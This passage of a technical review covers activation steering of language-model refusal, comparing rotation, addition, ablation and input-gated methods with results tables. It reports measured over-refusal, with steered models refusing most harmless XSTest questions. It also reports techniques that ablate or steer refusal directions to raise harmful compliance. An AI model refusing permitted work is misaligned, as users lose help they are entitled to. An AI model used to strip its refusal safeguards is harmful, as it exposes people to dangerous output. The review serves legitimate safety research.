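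Aparin and Gaintseva then varied β directly. The table shows perplexity on encyclopedia text as a multiple of its unsteered value, averaged over models and datasets. The last column shows by how many percentage points rotation with β = 1 improved the behaviour it was meant to change.

| Alignment γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Improvement in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
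| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 263 | 152 | 107 | 84 | 3.5 |

They emphasize the bottom row, where making the activation 20% longer cuts perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and barely affects the behaviour. But perplexity is still 84 times its normal value, so the model is still broken. At γ = 0.3, steering has already achieved most of its benefit, and the choice of β makes almost no difference. The norm therefore matters mainly when steering is stronger than is useful in practice.

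Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. The arithmetic of rotation is consistent with this. Rotating an activation from c = 0 to γ = 0.7 at a fixed norm shrinks the component perpendicular to s to 71% of its length. Scaling the norm by β = 1.2 raises this to 86%, and addition doesn't shrink the component at all. Later layers add updates whose size doesn't depend on the length of the activation they read, so a component that has shrunk is smaller relative to those updates.

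Preserving the norm can't by itself explain why a method is stable or unstable. In another comparison, they added the same vector to every token, and rescaling the results to their original norms made little difference. Turning every token by the same angle also preserves the norm, but at strong settings it raised perplexity far more than rescaled addition did.

The first token of the prompt may partly explain this. In the Llama and Qwen models, its activation can be far longer than those of other tokens, so adding a fixed vector hardly rotates it, whereas a method that prescribes an angle rotates it as much as the others. Steering every token except the first would test this explanation.

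### The least disruptive way to turn an activation

Rotation towards s follows the shortest arc, but many other activations have the same norm and alignment with s as the rotated one. If activations lay on a strongly curved surface, one of these might disrupt the model less.

Aparin and Gaintseva looked for signs of a better curved route by tilting the perpendicular part of the steered activation sideways while holding the norm and γ fixed. A tilt of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) raised perplexity by 22 to 23% on average. Tilting towards directions in which activations vary most did more damage than tilting in random directions. The untilted activation had the lowest perplexity in almost every case, and the exceptions were negligible. This is some evidence against a better curved route, but the test covered only eight combinations of setting and direction type, and many other directions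 in a space with thousands of dimensions remain untested.

Nguyen and colleagues search for a less disruptive activation systematically. Their method, COAST, first scales the original activation h and the target direction d to length 1. The new activation x must satisfy two constraints:

‖x‖ = 1 and d · x = α

Here α is the required alignment. The permitted points are like a circle of latitude on a globe with d as the pole. Among them, COAST looks for the point that minimizes

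(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ sets the penalty for a change in each direction. Ideally it would come from a list of all the features that steering should not change, and the formula would then give the average squared change in those features. No such list exists, so Nguyen and colleagues use the average of hhᵀ over activations from reference text. The penalty is therefore large in directions where activations usually have large components.

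A three-dimensional example shows why the shortest arc may not be the best choice. Let d be (1, 0, 0), h be (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the required alignment be 0.6. Spherical interpolation gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Every permitted point changes the first entry by 0.6, so only the other two entries affect the comparison. If the penalty is the squared change in the second entry plus 100 times the squared change in the third, spherical interpolation has a penalty of 0.0144 + 2.56, or about 2.57. The point (0.6, 0, 0.8) also has the required length and alignment, and its penalty is only 0.36, although it is farther from h.

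Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST only for weakening refusal, in four models. At matched harmful-compliance rates, COAST kept up to 20 points more benchmark accuracy than addition. Its harmful-compliance rate was up to 30 points higher than Angular Steering's. The comparison with spherical interpolation is more relevant to the choice of route. The table averages each method's results over a range of steering strengths.

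| Model | Harmful compliance: interpolation | Harmful compliance: COAST | Accuracy: interpolation | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The differences are small and mixed, and perplexity is nearly the same. Most of COAST's advantage over addition and Angular Steering probably comes from features it shares with spherical interpolation.

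Nguyen and colleagues suggest that spherical interpolation sometimes does better because COAST finds only an approximate minimum. Or Σ may be a poor measure of harm. In Qwen2.5-14B, the quantity COAST minimizes had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But these correlations include many steering strengths, and stronger steering both increases the quantity and lowers accuracy, so the plain distance between x and h might predict accuracy just as well.

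Even a large advantage for COAST would not have shown that activations lie on a curved surface. Σ can describe a flat cloud of points that is wider in some directions than in others, and such a cloud is enough to make the shortest arc suboptimal.

### How many dimensions control refusal?

Wang and Miehling use two signs to identify the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. As the subspace grows to that size, addition should get better at inducing the behaviour and ablation better at suppressing it. Beyond that size, neither should improve much. They count a steered reply as a success only if it is coherent.

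They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For safety refusals, they subtracted activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. For refusals in general contexts, they paired harmless questions with two replies, one that refused and one that answered, and subtracted the activations at the end of each reply. They then extracted the main directions from 200 such differences in three ways:

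- K-means clustering, which uses the average difference in each of k clusters. With one cluster, this is difference-in-means.
- PCA, which subtracts the overall average before looking for the main directions of variation.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD), which looks for the main directions without subtracting the average.

One dimension was enough for safety refusals in both models. All three constructions worked in Qwen, but only K-means and SVD worked in Llama. PCA's failure is expected because it subtracts the average difference, which is the refusal direction itself. For example, the differences (5, 1) and (5, −1) have an average of (5, 0), which lies along the first axis. PCA subtracts this average and finds only the second axis.

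The general tests used an instruction to refuse every request, even a harmless question about nuclear fusion. Five dimensions were not enough to control these refusals. In Llama, addition stopped improving after about three dimensions and ablation had little effect. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made many replies incoherent.

In Llama, ablating the general subspace also failed to suppress refusal of ordinary harmful requests, even though ablating a single direction from the safety data could do so. The general subspace must therefore have lacked a direction that matters for those requests. The number of dimensions was not the problem, so these results do not show that general refusal needs six or more.

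This may be because Wang and Miehling built the general subspace from activations recorded after the reply. The differences may therefore encode that the model has just refused, while controlling refusal requires a signal that it is about to refuse. Suppressing an instructed refusal may also require changing how the model follows instructions. Recording activations just before the reply, with and without the instruction, would help separate these explanations.

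### A learned rotation in 2 to 300 dimensions

Bunin and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in which an offset rotation acts. Unlike Angular Steering, their method learns both the subspace and the rotation. They ran this experiment on one 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose activations have 3,584 entries. They rotated every layer and used a judge model to score replies to harmful prompts from 1 (safe) to 4 (unsafe).

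Without steering, the average score was 2.62. A learned rotation in two dimensions barely changed it. Two versions of the method gave 2.62 and 2.73 when trained to strengthen refusal, and 2.58 and 2.65 when trained to weaken it. One version reached its full effect at about 20 dimensions and the other at about 35. At those sizes, strengthening refusal lowered the score to 1.00 and 1.01, and weakening it raised the score to 3.67 and 3.64. Larger subspaces, up to 300 dimensions, did not improve the results further.

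With 35 dimensions and only two layers rotated, strengthening refusal reduced the share of replies judged unsafe from 52% to at most 1%. Accuracy and perplexity stayed close to normal. In Falcon3-7B-Base, with 20 layers rotated, the share fell from 73% to between 20% and 29%, while no baseline brought it below 67%. But Bunin and colleagues did not measure over-refusal after steering, so a model that refused everything would have scored well. The training and test prompts came from the same distribution, and the tests did not include attacks designed to defeat the method.

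The learned two-dimensional rotation may have failed because training did not find a useful plane. In the same study, Angular Steering, which also rotates in two dimensions using an estimated plane, weakened refusal in the DeepSeek model but barely strengthened it.

In a suitable plane, offset rotation can even have nearly the same effect as addition. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts have components of 3 and −3 along the refusal direction, and both have a component of 50 along a second axis. A turn of 5 degrees changes the components along the refusal direction to about −1.4 and −7.3. The opposite turn changes them to about 7.3 and 1.4. In each case, both groups move by about 4.4 in the same direction, as they would with addition. So in principle, two dimensions can be enough to strengthen or weaken refusal whenever addition can.

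A baseline in the same study also shows that controlling refusal does not always require 20 dimensions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that learns a single direction from its effect on replies. Bunin and colleagues found that adding this direction at two layers lowered the share of unsafe replies in the DeepSeek model to 1 or 2%. However, it also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60% to 4%, while accuracy with the rotations was 58 to 65%. For this model, the extra dimensions seem to have helped preserve other abilities more than they helped control refusal.

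Bunin and colleagues also report that the activations after steering were nearly perpendicular both to the original activations and to those produced by methods based on the refusal direction. In their introduction, they interpret this as a sign that the structure relevant to safety extends well beyond the refusal direction. They are more cautious in their conclusion, because two unrelated directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular by default. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.017, so the angle between them is within about one degree of 90. They say that showing a single direction is insufficient would require constraining the rotation towards the refusal direction and measuring how much control is lost.

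The nearly perpendicular angle does show that the method controlled refusal without targeting the usual direction. The two versions of the method also reached different solutions on the same model and layer. Many subspaces may work, and if so, the number of dimensions in any one of them is weak evidence of how many the model itself uses for refusal.

### Why the counts differ

The estimates of one, more than five and about 20 dimensions come from different experiments and need not conflict. Wang and Miehling estimated their subspaces from differences between activations, which can miss an important direction. Bunin and colleagues trained theirs to change replies, which can include directions that protect fluency or reasoning. Both studies tested few models.

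The number of dimensions needed also depends on the operation. Adding a single direction can shift every prompt's activation by the same amount. Offset rotation can do this only if the subspace contains a component that all prompts share, such as the component of 50 in the example. Target-angle rotation doesn't need a shared component, because it moves every activation to the chosen angle wherever it starts. We therefore can't use an experiment on offset rotation to predict how many dimensions target-angle rotation needs.

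Adding and ablating the same directions can also give different estimates of the number of refusal dimensions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* tested the five most important directions its method found in Qwen 3 8B. Adding the second direction induced some refusals but soon made the model write garbage, and adding the third, fourth or fifth had little or no effect. The paper does not establish whether this difference between addition and ablation reflects the structure of refusal or a mistake in the implementation.

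Results also vary with the type of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that ablating a safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% on requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. Ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 refusal types suppressed 70 to 87% of refusals across three models. Refusals outside safety can therefore share a strong single direction, although Wang and Miehling did not find one for instructed refusals.

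Some studies count dimensions without steering. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes substantially more principal components to account for 80% of the variance in activations for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful prompts. The difference may partly reflect variety in the prompts. If the harmless requests that trigger refusal cover more topics, their activations will spread in more directions even if one direction controls all the refusals.

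The number of dimensions may also depend on how developers train a model to refuse. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct using the stable rank. Labunets took the difference between each harmful prompt's activation and the harmless mean, added up the squared lengths of these differences, and divided the total by the part of it that lies along their strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the differences lie along one line and 2 if they are spread equally over two perpendicular directions. For 60 harmful prompts, the values were between about 1 and 3.

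Labunets traces these low values to the repetitive openings of refusals. If every training reply starts with the same word, training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in similar directions. To test this, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. Among copies that refused at similar rates before ablation, those with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating the refusal direction weakened their refusals less.

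This suggests a way to make refusal more robust, but the evidence comes from one small model and one form of attack. Labunets did not test whether ablating several directions would defeat the varied training, and considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence. The result is still a reason to expect the number of dimensions to differ between models, even for the same type of refusal.

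### Several directions without curvature

Many directions can control refusal without any curvature. Wollschläger and colleagues describe the directions they found as a cone. If b₁ to b_n are perpendicular directions of length 1, the cone consists of all their sums with non-negative weights, apart from zero:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_n b_n, with every λ ≥ 0

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between the positive axes. It has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points, unlike an arc on a circle.

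Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They drew 256 directions from each cone and tested whether ablating them weakened refusal and adding them induced it. The directions controlled refusal less reliably as the number of dimensions grew, though larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

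A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it uses only one linear score. Suppose a model refuses when c₁ + c₂ is greater than 4, harmful prompts have the components (3, 3), and harmless prompts have (0, 0). Ablating any direction between the positive axes leaves a harmful prompt with a sum of at most 3, so the model answers. Adding a vector of length 5 along any of these directions gives a harmless prompt a sum of at least 5, so the model refuses. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone therefore passes both the ablation test and the addition test.

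Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for evidence of separate mechanisms. They first found that ablating one direction in earlier layers could change how strongly a perpendicular direction appeared in later layers. They then searched for directions that had little effect on each other throughout the model, and found several that could each weaken refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect.

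This is better evidence than perpendicularity alone that there are several contributions to refusal, but the contributions could still add up to one linear score, as c₁ and c₂ do in the example. The interactions between perpendicular directions show that the model transforms activations nonlinearly in the layers between them. This is compatible with activations that lie on a flat surface at every layer.

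*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found 11 refusal directions, whose cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a weighted sum of a small number of learned features, the study found that the refusal types share a core of features and differ in others. Adding different directions mostly changed the style of the refusals. One direction produced replies stressing that the model is not human, while another produced brief statements of confusion. A shared straight direction plus a different straight direction for each style would explain this pattern without curvature.

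Evidence for curvature would have to rule out such sums. One sign of curvature would be a pair of directions that each control refusal well while the directions between them fail. The cones provide little support for this, because Wollschläger and colleagues report that control tends to weaken first at the edges of a cone, not between them.

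## Steering that depends on the input

Most of the steering methods described so far treat all prompts the same or nearly the same way. This is adequate for testing whether a direction controls refusal. But a deployed model receives mostly harmless prompts, and a vector that makes it refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by changing an activation only when the prompt or the activation meets a condition.

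### Why a fixed shift causes over-refusal

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along the refusal direction is above 0. Suppose also that this component is 2 for plain harmful requests, −3 for disguised harmful requests, −6 for ordinary harmless prompts, and −2 for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model then refuses only the plain harmful requests.

Adding 4 to every component raises the disguised requests to 1 and the dangerous-sounding harmless prompts to 2, so the model now refuses both. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0 to −4. Adding a constant can't change the order of the prompts, so any steering strength that makes the model refuse the disguised requests also makes it refuse the harmless prompts that score above them.

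In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off with seven jailbreak methods and 100 harmful questions. They measured over-refusal with the safe questions in XSTest, which are worded to resemble harmful ones. Adding a refusal vector to every prompt raised the share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted from 48% to 100%, but cut the share of safe questions it answered from 92% to 4%. For Gemma-2-9B, that share fell from 82% to 6%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 72% of the safe questions, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 96% to 1%.

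A better vector reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One baseline in the study, Surgical, subtracts the part of the vector associated with false refusals and adds the rest to every prompt. With it, Llama resisted 83% of attacks and answered 62% of the safe questions. Gemma answered slightly more safe questions than it did without steering, but resisted only 42% of attacks.

### Why a rule with a condition is nonlinear

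A conditional rule can use one direction to decide and another to act:

h′ = h + g(h) α r̂

Here g(h) is 1 if w · h is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Let the first entry of an activation be its component along the refusal direction, and let the second measure harmfulness. The disguised request might be at (−3, 2) and the dangerous-sounding harmless prompt at (−2, 0). A rule that adds 4 to the first entry whenever the second is above 1 moves the request to (1, 2) and leaves the harmless prompt unchanged. This reverses the order of their refusal components, which a fixed shift cannot do because it adds the same amount to both.

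The rule is not affine, even though both of its possible actions, adding a vector and doing nothing, are. An affine map sends the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their results. This rule leaves (−3, 0) unchanged and sends (−3, 2) to (1, 2), so if it were affine, it would send their midpoint, (−3, 1), to (−1, 1). Instead, it leaves (−3, 1) unchanged.

The steering rule is nonlinear, even though harmfulness and refusal are both straight directions in the example. The success of a conditional method, like the success of target-angle rotation, is therefore not evidence of curvature.

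### Conditional activation steering

An early and influential version of this idea comes from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Their method, CAST, works as follows:

1. Condition vector. They ran the model on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from 45 categories and as many harmless Alpaca instructions, and averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens. After subtracting the overall mean, they applied PCA and took the first component, c.
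2. Similarity test. For a new prompt, CAST projects the activation h onto c and calculates the cosine similarity between h and this projection.
3. Threshold and layer. A search over the training prompts finds the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison (above or below) that give the highest F1 score.
4. Refusal vector. A second vector, v, comes from harmless instructions followed by typical openings of either refusals or compliant answers. The researchers chose its strength and layers by hand.
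5. Action. If the prompt passes the test, CAST adds v to the activations at the chosen layers for the rest of the reply.

The similarity in the second step simplifies to

|c · h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

Because the test takes an absolute value, the sign of the activation's component along c doesn't affect the score. With c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6. The boundary is therefore a double cone around the line through c, not a flat surface. In practice, CAST also applies tanh to each entry of the projection, but an activation and its exact opposite still get the same score.

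For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8B model based on Llama 3, the search selected layer 7 and a rule that triggers when the similarity is *below* 0.048, so CAST steers this model when the activation is within roughly 3 degrees of perpendicular to the condition vector.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table shows refusal rates for three of their models.

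| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B, which has had more safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

The refusal rate reflects errors from both the test and the refusal vector. Suppose the vector always produced a refusal, and the test was as likely to trigger on harmful prompts the model would have refused anyway as on other harmful prompts. The test would then have to catch about 79% of harmful prompts to raise Hermes's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3%. If the vector sometimes failed, the test would have to catch more. Reporting how often the test triggered, separately from the refusal rate, would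 show whether the errors came from the test or the vector.

The low error rate on harmless prompts is probably optimistic. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from Alpaca, which has few instructions that sound dangerous. The harmful test prompts belonged to the same 45 categories as the harmful training prompts, and none of the test prompts was a jailbreak.

CAST can also reverse the comparison and act on every prompt that fails the test. A developer could use this to build a health assistant that refuses all other topics. Lee and colleagues trained conditions for five topics and found that such a restriction also excluded four topics absent from training, including gambling and malware, which makes sense because the condition only has to detect the permitted topic. The restriction worked better when the permitted topic was distinctive. For example, restricting the model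 to hate speech excluded other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

### AlphaSteer and selective linear maps

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It multiplies each activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. They find such a matrix in two stages. First, they collect harmless activations as the columns of a matrix H and find the null space, which contains the directions in which these activations have no component. It is spanned by the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero. If the columns of U are those eigenvectors, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, so it sends every activation in H to zero.

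Next, AlphaSteer writes Δ as the product MP and fits M by least squares so that MP sends harmful activations as close to r as possible, with a penalty on large entries. Whatever M is, MP sends the harmless activations in H to zero. Real harmless activations usually have at least a small component in every direction, so AlphaSteer treats a fixed share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, and steering therefore moves harmless activations slightly.

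Suppose activations are two-dimensional, with all harmless ones on the horizontal axis, at points such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), and harmful ones at (3, 1) and (5, 1). Let r be (0, 3), and let Δ have the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). Then Δ sends both harmless activations to (0, 0) and both harmful ones to r, so a single linear map can steer the harmful activations and leave the harmless ones unchanged.

This method's weakness is that the push is proportional to the component outside the harmless directions. A disguised request at (5, 0.2) gets a push of only (0, 0.6), a fifth of the full push. One at (5, −1) gets (0, −3), which moves it away from refusal.

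Overlap can make the method fail even when a flat boundary separates the groups. Suppose the harmless activations are (5, 0) and (3, 1), and a harmful one is (4, 3). The horizontal line at height 2 separates them. But (4, 3) equals 3 × (3, 1) − (5, 0), so any linear map that sends both harmless activations to zero also sends the harmful one to zero. The approximate version of the method would use the direction in which the harmless activations have the smallest components, about (−0.09, 1.00). If the harmful activation gets the full push, (3, 1) gets 28% of it and (5, 0) gets 17% in the opposite direction. If a harmful and a harmless prompt produce the same activation, no rule based on that activation, linear or not, can distinguish them.

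The results suggest that overlap was not a serious problem for the prompts in the study. The table compares AlphaSteer with CAST, as implemented by Sheng and colleagues. "School maths" is accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark, and "Harder maths" is accuracy on MATH500.

| Model | Method | Attacks resisted | Safe XSTest questions answered | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% | 45% |
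| | CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% | 67% |
| | CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% | 44% |
| | CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% | 43% |

AlphaSteer kept most of the fixed vector's protection, and the share of safe questions answered fell by at most 3 points. It did worst in Llama against attacks that hide the request in a cipher, resisting 63% of them. As designed, the matrix produced much shorter vectors for harmless prompts than for harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues did not establish whether the method works on larger models or on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

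CAST's scores show that a test can fail on inputs unlike the ones it was built to separate. CAST let through most of the deceptively worded safe questions, but no model using it solved any of the mathematics problems. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the test classifying mathematics as malicious. A rule that triggers on *low* similarity, like the one selected for Hermes, could easily do this, because inputs unlike either training group may have little component along c. The result depends on how a rival group implemented and tuned CAST, but the original evaluation on Alpaca could not have revealed the problem.

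AlphaSteer's advantage shrank in another group's tests. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 harmful prompts from seven categories of the BeaverTails dataset. The model responded safely to 72.4% of them without steering, 77.1% with AlphaSteer, 69.1% with CAST and 87.1% with ordinary addition.

These prompts are mostly direct requests, whereas the earlier study used jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often wrap a request in long or strange text, which may give their activations large components in directions that harmless prompts rarely use. A plainly worded harmful question looks more like a harmless question, so a null-space method may steer it less strongly. Measuring the length of Δh for both kinds of harmful prompt would test this explanation.

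### Spherical Steering and its gate

Spherical Steering makes the size of a rotation depend on the activation. Its target is a unit vector μ, and the opposite vector, −μ, represents the unwanted behaviour. You and colleagues used truthful answers for the first pole and false ones for the second. With cos θ as the cosine similarity between the activation and μ, the gate calculates

δ = −tanh(κ cos θ)

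This is positive when the activation is nearer the unwanted pole. The fraction of the way to rotate towards μ is then

t = α (δ − β) / (1 − β)

limited to values between 0 and 1. If β is 0, the method rotates only activations that are nearer the unwanted pole. A higher β makes steering rarer, and α scales its strength. Unlike the adaptive mask, this gate does not create a sudden jump, because the rotation shrinks to zero as δ approaches β.

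The amount of rotation can still change quickly with the angle between the activation and the target. With κ = 20, β = 0.3 and α = 0.8, all values that You and colleagues suggest or test, rotation starts when an activation is about 90.9 degrees from the target. At 93 degrees, the activation already rotates slightly more than halfway towards the target. Since most activations are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, a small error in μ could change which ones the method rotates.

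You et al. tested their method on truthfulness, common sense, general knowledge and reading comprehension, but not on refusal. On TruthfulQA, it raised the average of three multiple-choice scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38% to 53%, while the best alternative reached 42%. It also raised a combined measure of truth and informativeness in written answers from 48% to 55%.

The gate seems to have preserved the quality of the written answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, quality stayed stable up to the maximum steering strength with the gate, but fell sharply above α = 0.6 without it.

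Too much steering towards truth also produced an error that resembles over-refusal. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, increasing α from 0.4 to 1 raised the share of truthful answers from 49% to 97% but lowered the share of informative ones from 97% to 12%. A model can avoid false statements by saying almost nothing, just as it can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything. The gate was active in this experiment, though with a permissive threshold, so the steering strength still needs a limit when a gate is used.

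### The Conditional Optimal Bridge

Spherical Steering uses the same target for every activation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* describes COBRAS, a method that calculates a separate direction for each activation. COBRAS scales all activations to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and starts from samples of desired and undesired activations.

COBRAS first assigns a weight to every pair of one undesired and one desired activation. Nearby pairs get more weight, but each undesired activation must have the same total weight as the other undesired ones, and each desired activation the same total as the other desired ones. This is a discrete form of the Schrödinger bridge problem, which is to move one distribution to another while departing as little as possible from random motion.

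To steer an activation x, the method calculates

(weighted average of arrows from x towards desired samples) − (weighted average of arrows from x towards undesired samples)

Each arrow points along the surface of the sphere, and its length is the angle between x and the sample. The weights depend on the pairing and on how close the samples are to x. COBRAS takes a short step in the resulting direction, recalculates the direction, and repeats, so the path can bend. At the end, it restores the activation's original norm.

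Two factors control the total distance. One reduces steering for activations that already point towards the desired side. The other, the support gate, reduces it for prompts unlike those used to fit the method. The gate ranks a new prompt among familiar reference prompts by similarity to the fitted samples. If the cutoff is the 90th percentile, a prompt less familiar than 95% of the reference prompts gets half the steering, and one less familiar than all of them gets none.

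The main experiments covered helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity, but not refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 43.0% to 68.1%, compared with 63.5% for Spherical Steering and 61.0% for addition.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the support gate weakened performance on tasks other than the one used to fit the method. Several rival methods, which had no such gate, lost substantial accuracy on school mathematics in the same model. The researchers also fitted a simpler gate, based on nearest neighbours, to four steering methods, including ordinary addition. All four then kept their accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge close to the unsteered level, but their truthfulness scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. With this gate, COBRAS scored 63.6% and Spherical Steering 61.7%. Such a gate can therefore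 protect other abilities whether a method rotates activations or adds to them.

Activations also lie only approximately on a sphere. Last-token norms varied by 2.5 to 7.3% in the four models of this study. The forum post *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* reports variation of typically 10 to 15% in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen models. Steering does not require equal norms if it restores each activation's own norm, but a method that compares only directions ignores any information the norms might contain.

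### Separating the gate from the rotation

Testing whether rotation itself helps requires holding the gate fixed and changing only the operation. Wang and colleagues attempted this for refusal-related steering with CAM-Steer. For each of seven categories of harm, the method computes a risk score from 0 to 1 by comparing an activation's similarity to an average unsafe prompt with its similarity to an average safe one. It then combines the seven categories' directions according to these scores and rotates the last prompt token's activation, by a larger angle when the risk is higher.

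On the BeaverTails prompts, this raised the share of safe responses from 86.4% to 93.8% in Qwen3-8B, from 72.4% to 92.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 94.4% to 97.5% in Gemma-2-9B. Using a fixed angle instead of a variable one whenever the gate triggered lowered that share by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Using one detector and one direction for all harms lowered it by 1.3 to 5.8 points.

Wang and colleagues then replaced rotation with addition, using the same risk scores and directions. The last column of the table shows a version of addition that moves each activation exactly as far as rotation does.

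| Model | Rotation | Addition | Addition, rescaled to the original norm | Addition, matched for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 87.4% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% | 97.1% |

They conclude that the spherical update itself is more effective. However, none of the three versions of addition turns the activation h by the same angle as rotation. The first two add a vector of length ‖h‖ sin θ at right angles to h, which turns h by arctan(sin θ). For most categories in Qwen3, the maximum angle was 150 degrees. At that setting, the first two versions turn the activation by only 27 degrees, and the distance-matched version turns it by 63 degrees.

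In Llama the angles were much closer, at 30 degrees for rotation and about 27 degrees for each version of addition. But defence in this model appears very sensitive to steering strength. The vectors in the distance-matched version were at most 8% longer than those in plain addition, yet the share of safe responses was almost 7 percentage points higher. Rotation's remaining 2-point advantage could therefore come from its slightly larger angle. Addition with rescaling can reproduce such a rotation exactly, so a comparison matched in both angle and norm could not show any difference.

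*GGSS* (2026), a study of reducing bias in models that process images and text, also compared rotation with addition under the same gate. In models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the difference was within sampling noise. In a model with 12 billion, rotation reduced bias significantly more than addition did, and it avoided the 6.3-point drop that addition caused on a general benchmark. Rotation may be safer in some models, though this result does not concern refusal.

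A gate can also distort a comparison between directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied a gated rotation in the style of Spherical Steering to several directions, after matching their effects on neutral text. On the task itself, however, some directions received a larger intervention than others. The paper warns that some of its rotation results combine the effects of the geometry and the gate, and it did not run the ungated version that would separate them.

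### Missed requests, false triggers and broken text

An input-dependent method can fail to act on a harmful prompt, act on a harmless one, or act on the right prompt and ruin the reply. These errors have different causes, and a single success rate doesn't show how often each occurs.

CAM-Steer's risk score starts to rise at a point that 95% of safe calibration prompts fall below, and reaches its maximum at the median of the unsafe ones. By design, about one safe prompt in 20 gets some steering, and half of the unsafe prompts get less than the full amount. On benchmarks of ordinary harmless tasks, its gate triggered on none of the inputs in Qwen3, 3.8% in Llama and 16.2% in Gemma.

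Even a false-trigger rate of 3.8% matters when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the gate catches every one, about 97% of the prompts that trigger it are still harmless, so its interventions need to be mild. Gemma's results are encouraging because its false triggers mostly produced small rotations and its accuracy on reasoning and coding did not fall. A gate that switches a strong refusal vector fully on, as CAST does, turns far more of its false triggers into refusals.

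Conditional methods over-refused less than fixed addition in both studies. In Llama, fixed addition scored 85% on the safe XSTest questions. CAM-Steer scored 96%, and it also responded safely to more of the harmful prompts. Sheng and colleagues found a much larger gap between their fixed vector and AlphaSteer, probably because the two studies used different vectors and strengths.

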